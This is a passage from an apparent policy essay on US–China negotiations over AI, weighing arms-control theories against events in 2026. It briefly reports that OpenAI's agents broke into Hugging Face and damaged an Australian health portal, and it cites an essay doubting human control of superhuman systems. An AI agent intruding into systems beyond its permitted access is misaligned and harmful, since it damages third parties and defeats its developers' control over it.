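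The controls have been an important Chinese grievance since Geneva. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each develop their strengths rather than guard against one another, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The closest interwar parallel is Versailles, whose limits the victors imposed, rather than the ratio that Japan negotiated. The parallel is limited because China hasn't lost a war or signed anything, so a Chinese company that rents chips in a third country isn't breaking a promise its government made. Still, if the two countries ever negotiate a limit, Chinese leaders will have to explain at home why they are accepting more restrictions on top of the controls. Ward would expect Chinese nationalists to exploit the issue.

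### Is the United States being lulled?

The lulling effect needs an agreement that makes people feel safe, and none exists. Calls for restraint in 2026 came from people who felt less safe. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a system far more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

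Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both of these short pauses followed accidents, and nobody at either company claimed that China had become less dangerous.

Competition, however, discouraged restraint. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Holding back only while ahead is how Mearsheimer expects a state to behave. Britain's unilateral halt after the First World War had shown the risk of holding back regardless of rivals.

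Trump has not sounded lulled either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying just after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the Shenzhen summit he rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. After his return he promised more data centers at home and said he would stop American companies from building them abroad.

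Dodge predicts that voters will push an elected government toward agreements, and a defender of this view could point to the change in Trump's tone. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, and by 20 November he was announcing joint ones. In between, his party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, where voters from both parties showed their opposition to unchecked building of data centers. But critics of the data centers complain mostly about noise and damage to the environment, which have little to do with China. The administration also tightened the chip rules in November. The lulling argument would have better support if members of Congress began to cite the dialogue as a reason to relax those rules or to spend less on defending American networks.

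### Which predictions have to wait?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI, so nobody can yet say which would cheat on one. Their understandings on nuclear command and military decisions don't show this either, because a violation would probably stay secret. The main claim of Coe and Vaynman's theory also remains untested, because neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into a data center or had to refuse them entry.

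Nuclear diplomacy hints at how talks on numerical limits for AI might go. In Shenzhen the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Global Times promptly objected that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the others. If the Chinese government shares this view, it would probably object to negotiations over computing power on the same grounds. Trump said on the flight home that it is very hard for someone with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

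The incident channel may provide the first real test. Suppose a company in one country discovers that its AI agent has damaged something in the other, and the victim hasn't noticed. Dodge would expect an American government to report the damage and a Chinese one to keep quiet. A structural realist would expect both to keep quiet, while an institutionalist would expect both to report at least some incidents, in the hope that the other would do the same.

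Outsiders might misread a public count of AI incidents. The two recent incidents that VOA describes, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, both involved OpenAI's systems. That could mean that American AI agents cause more trouble, or only that American companies and their victims are more likely to talk about it. If the second explanation is right, the count would make the more open country look like the worse offender.
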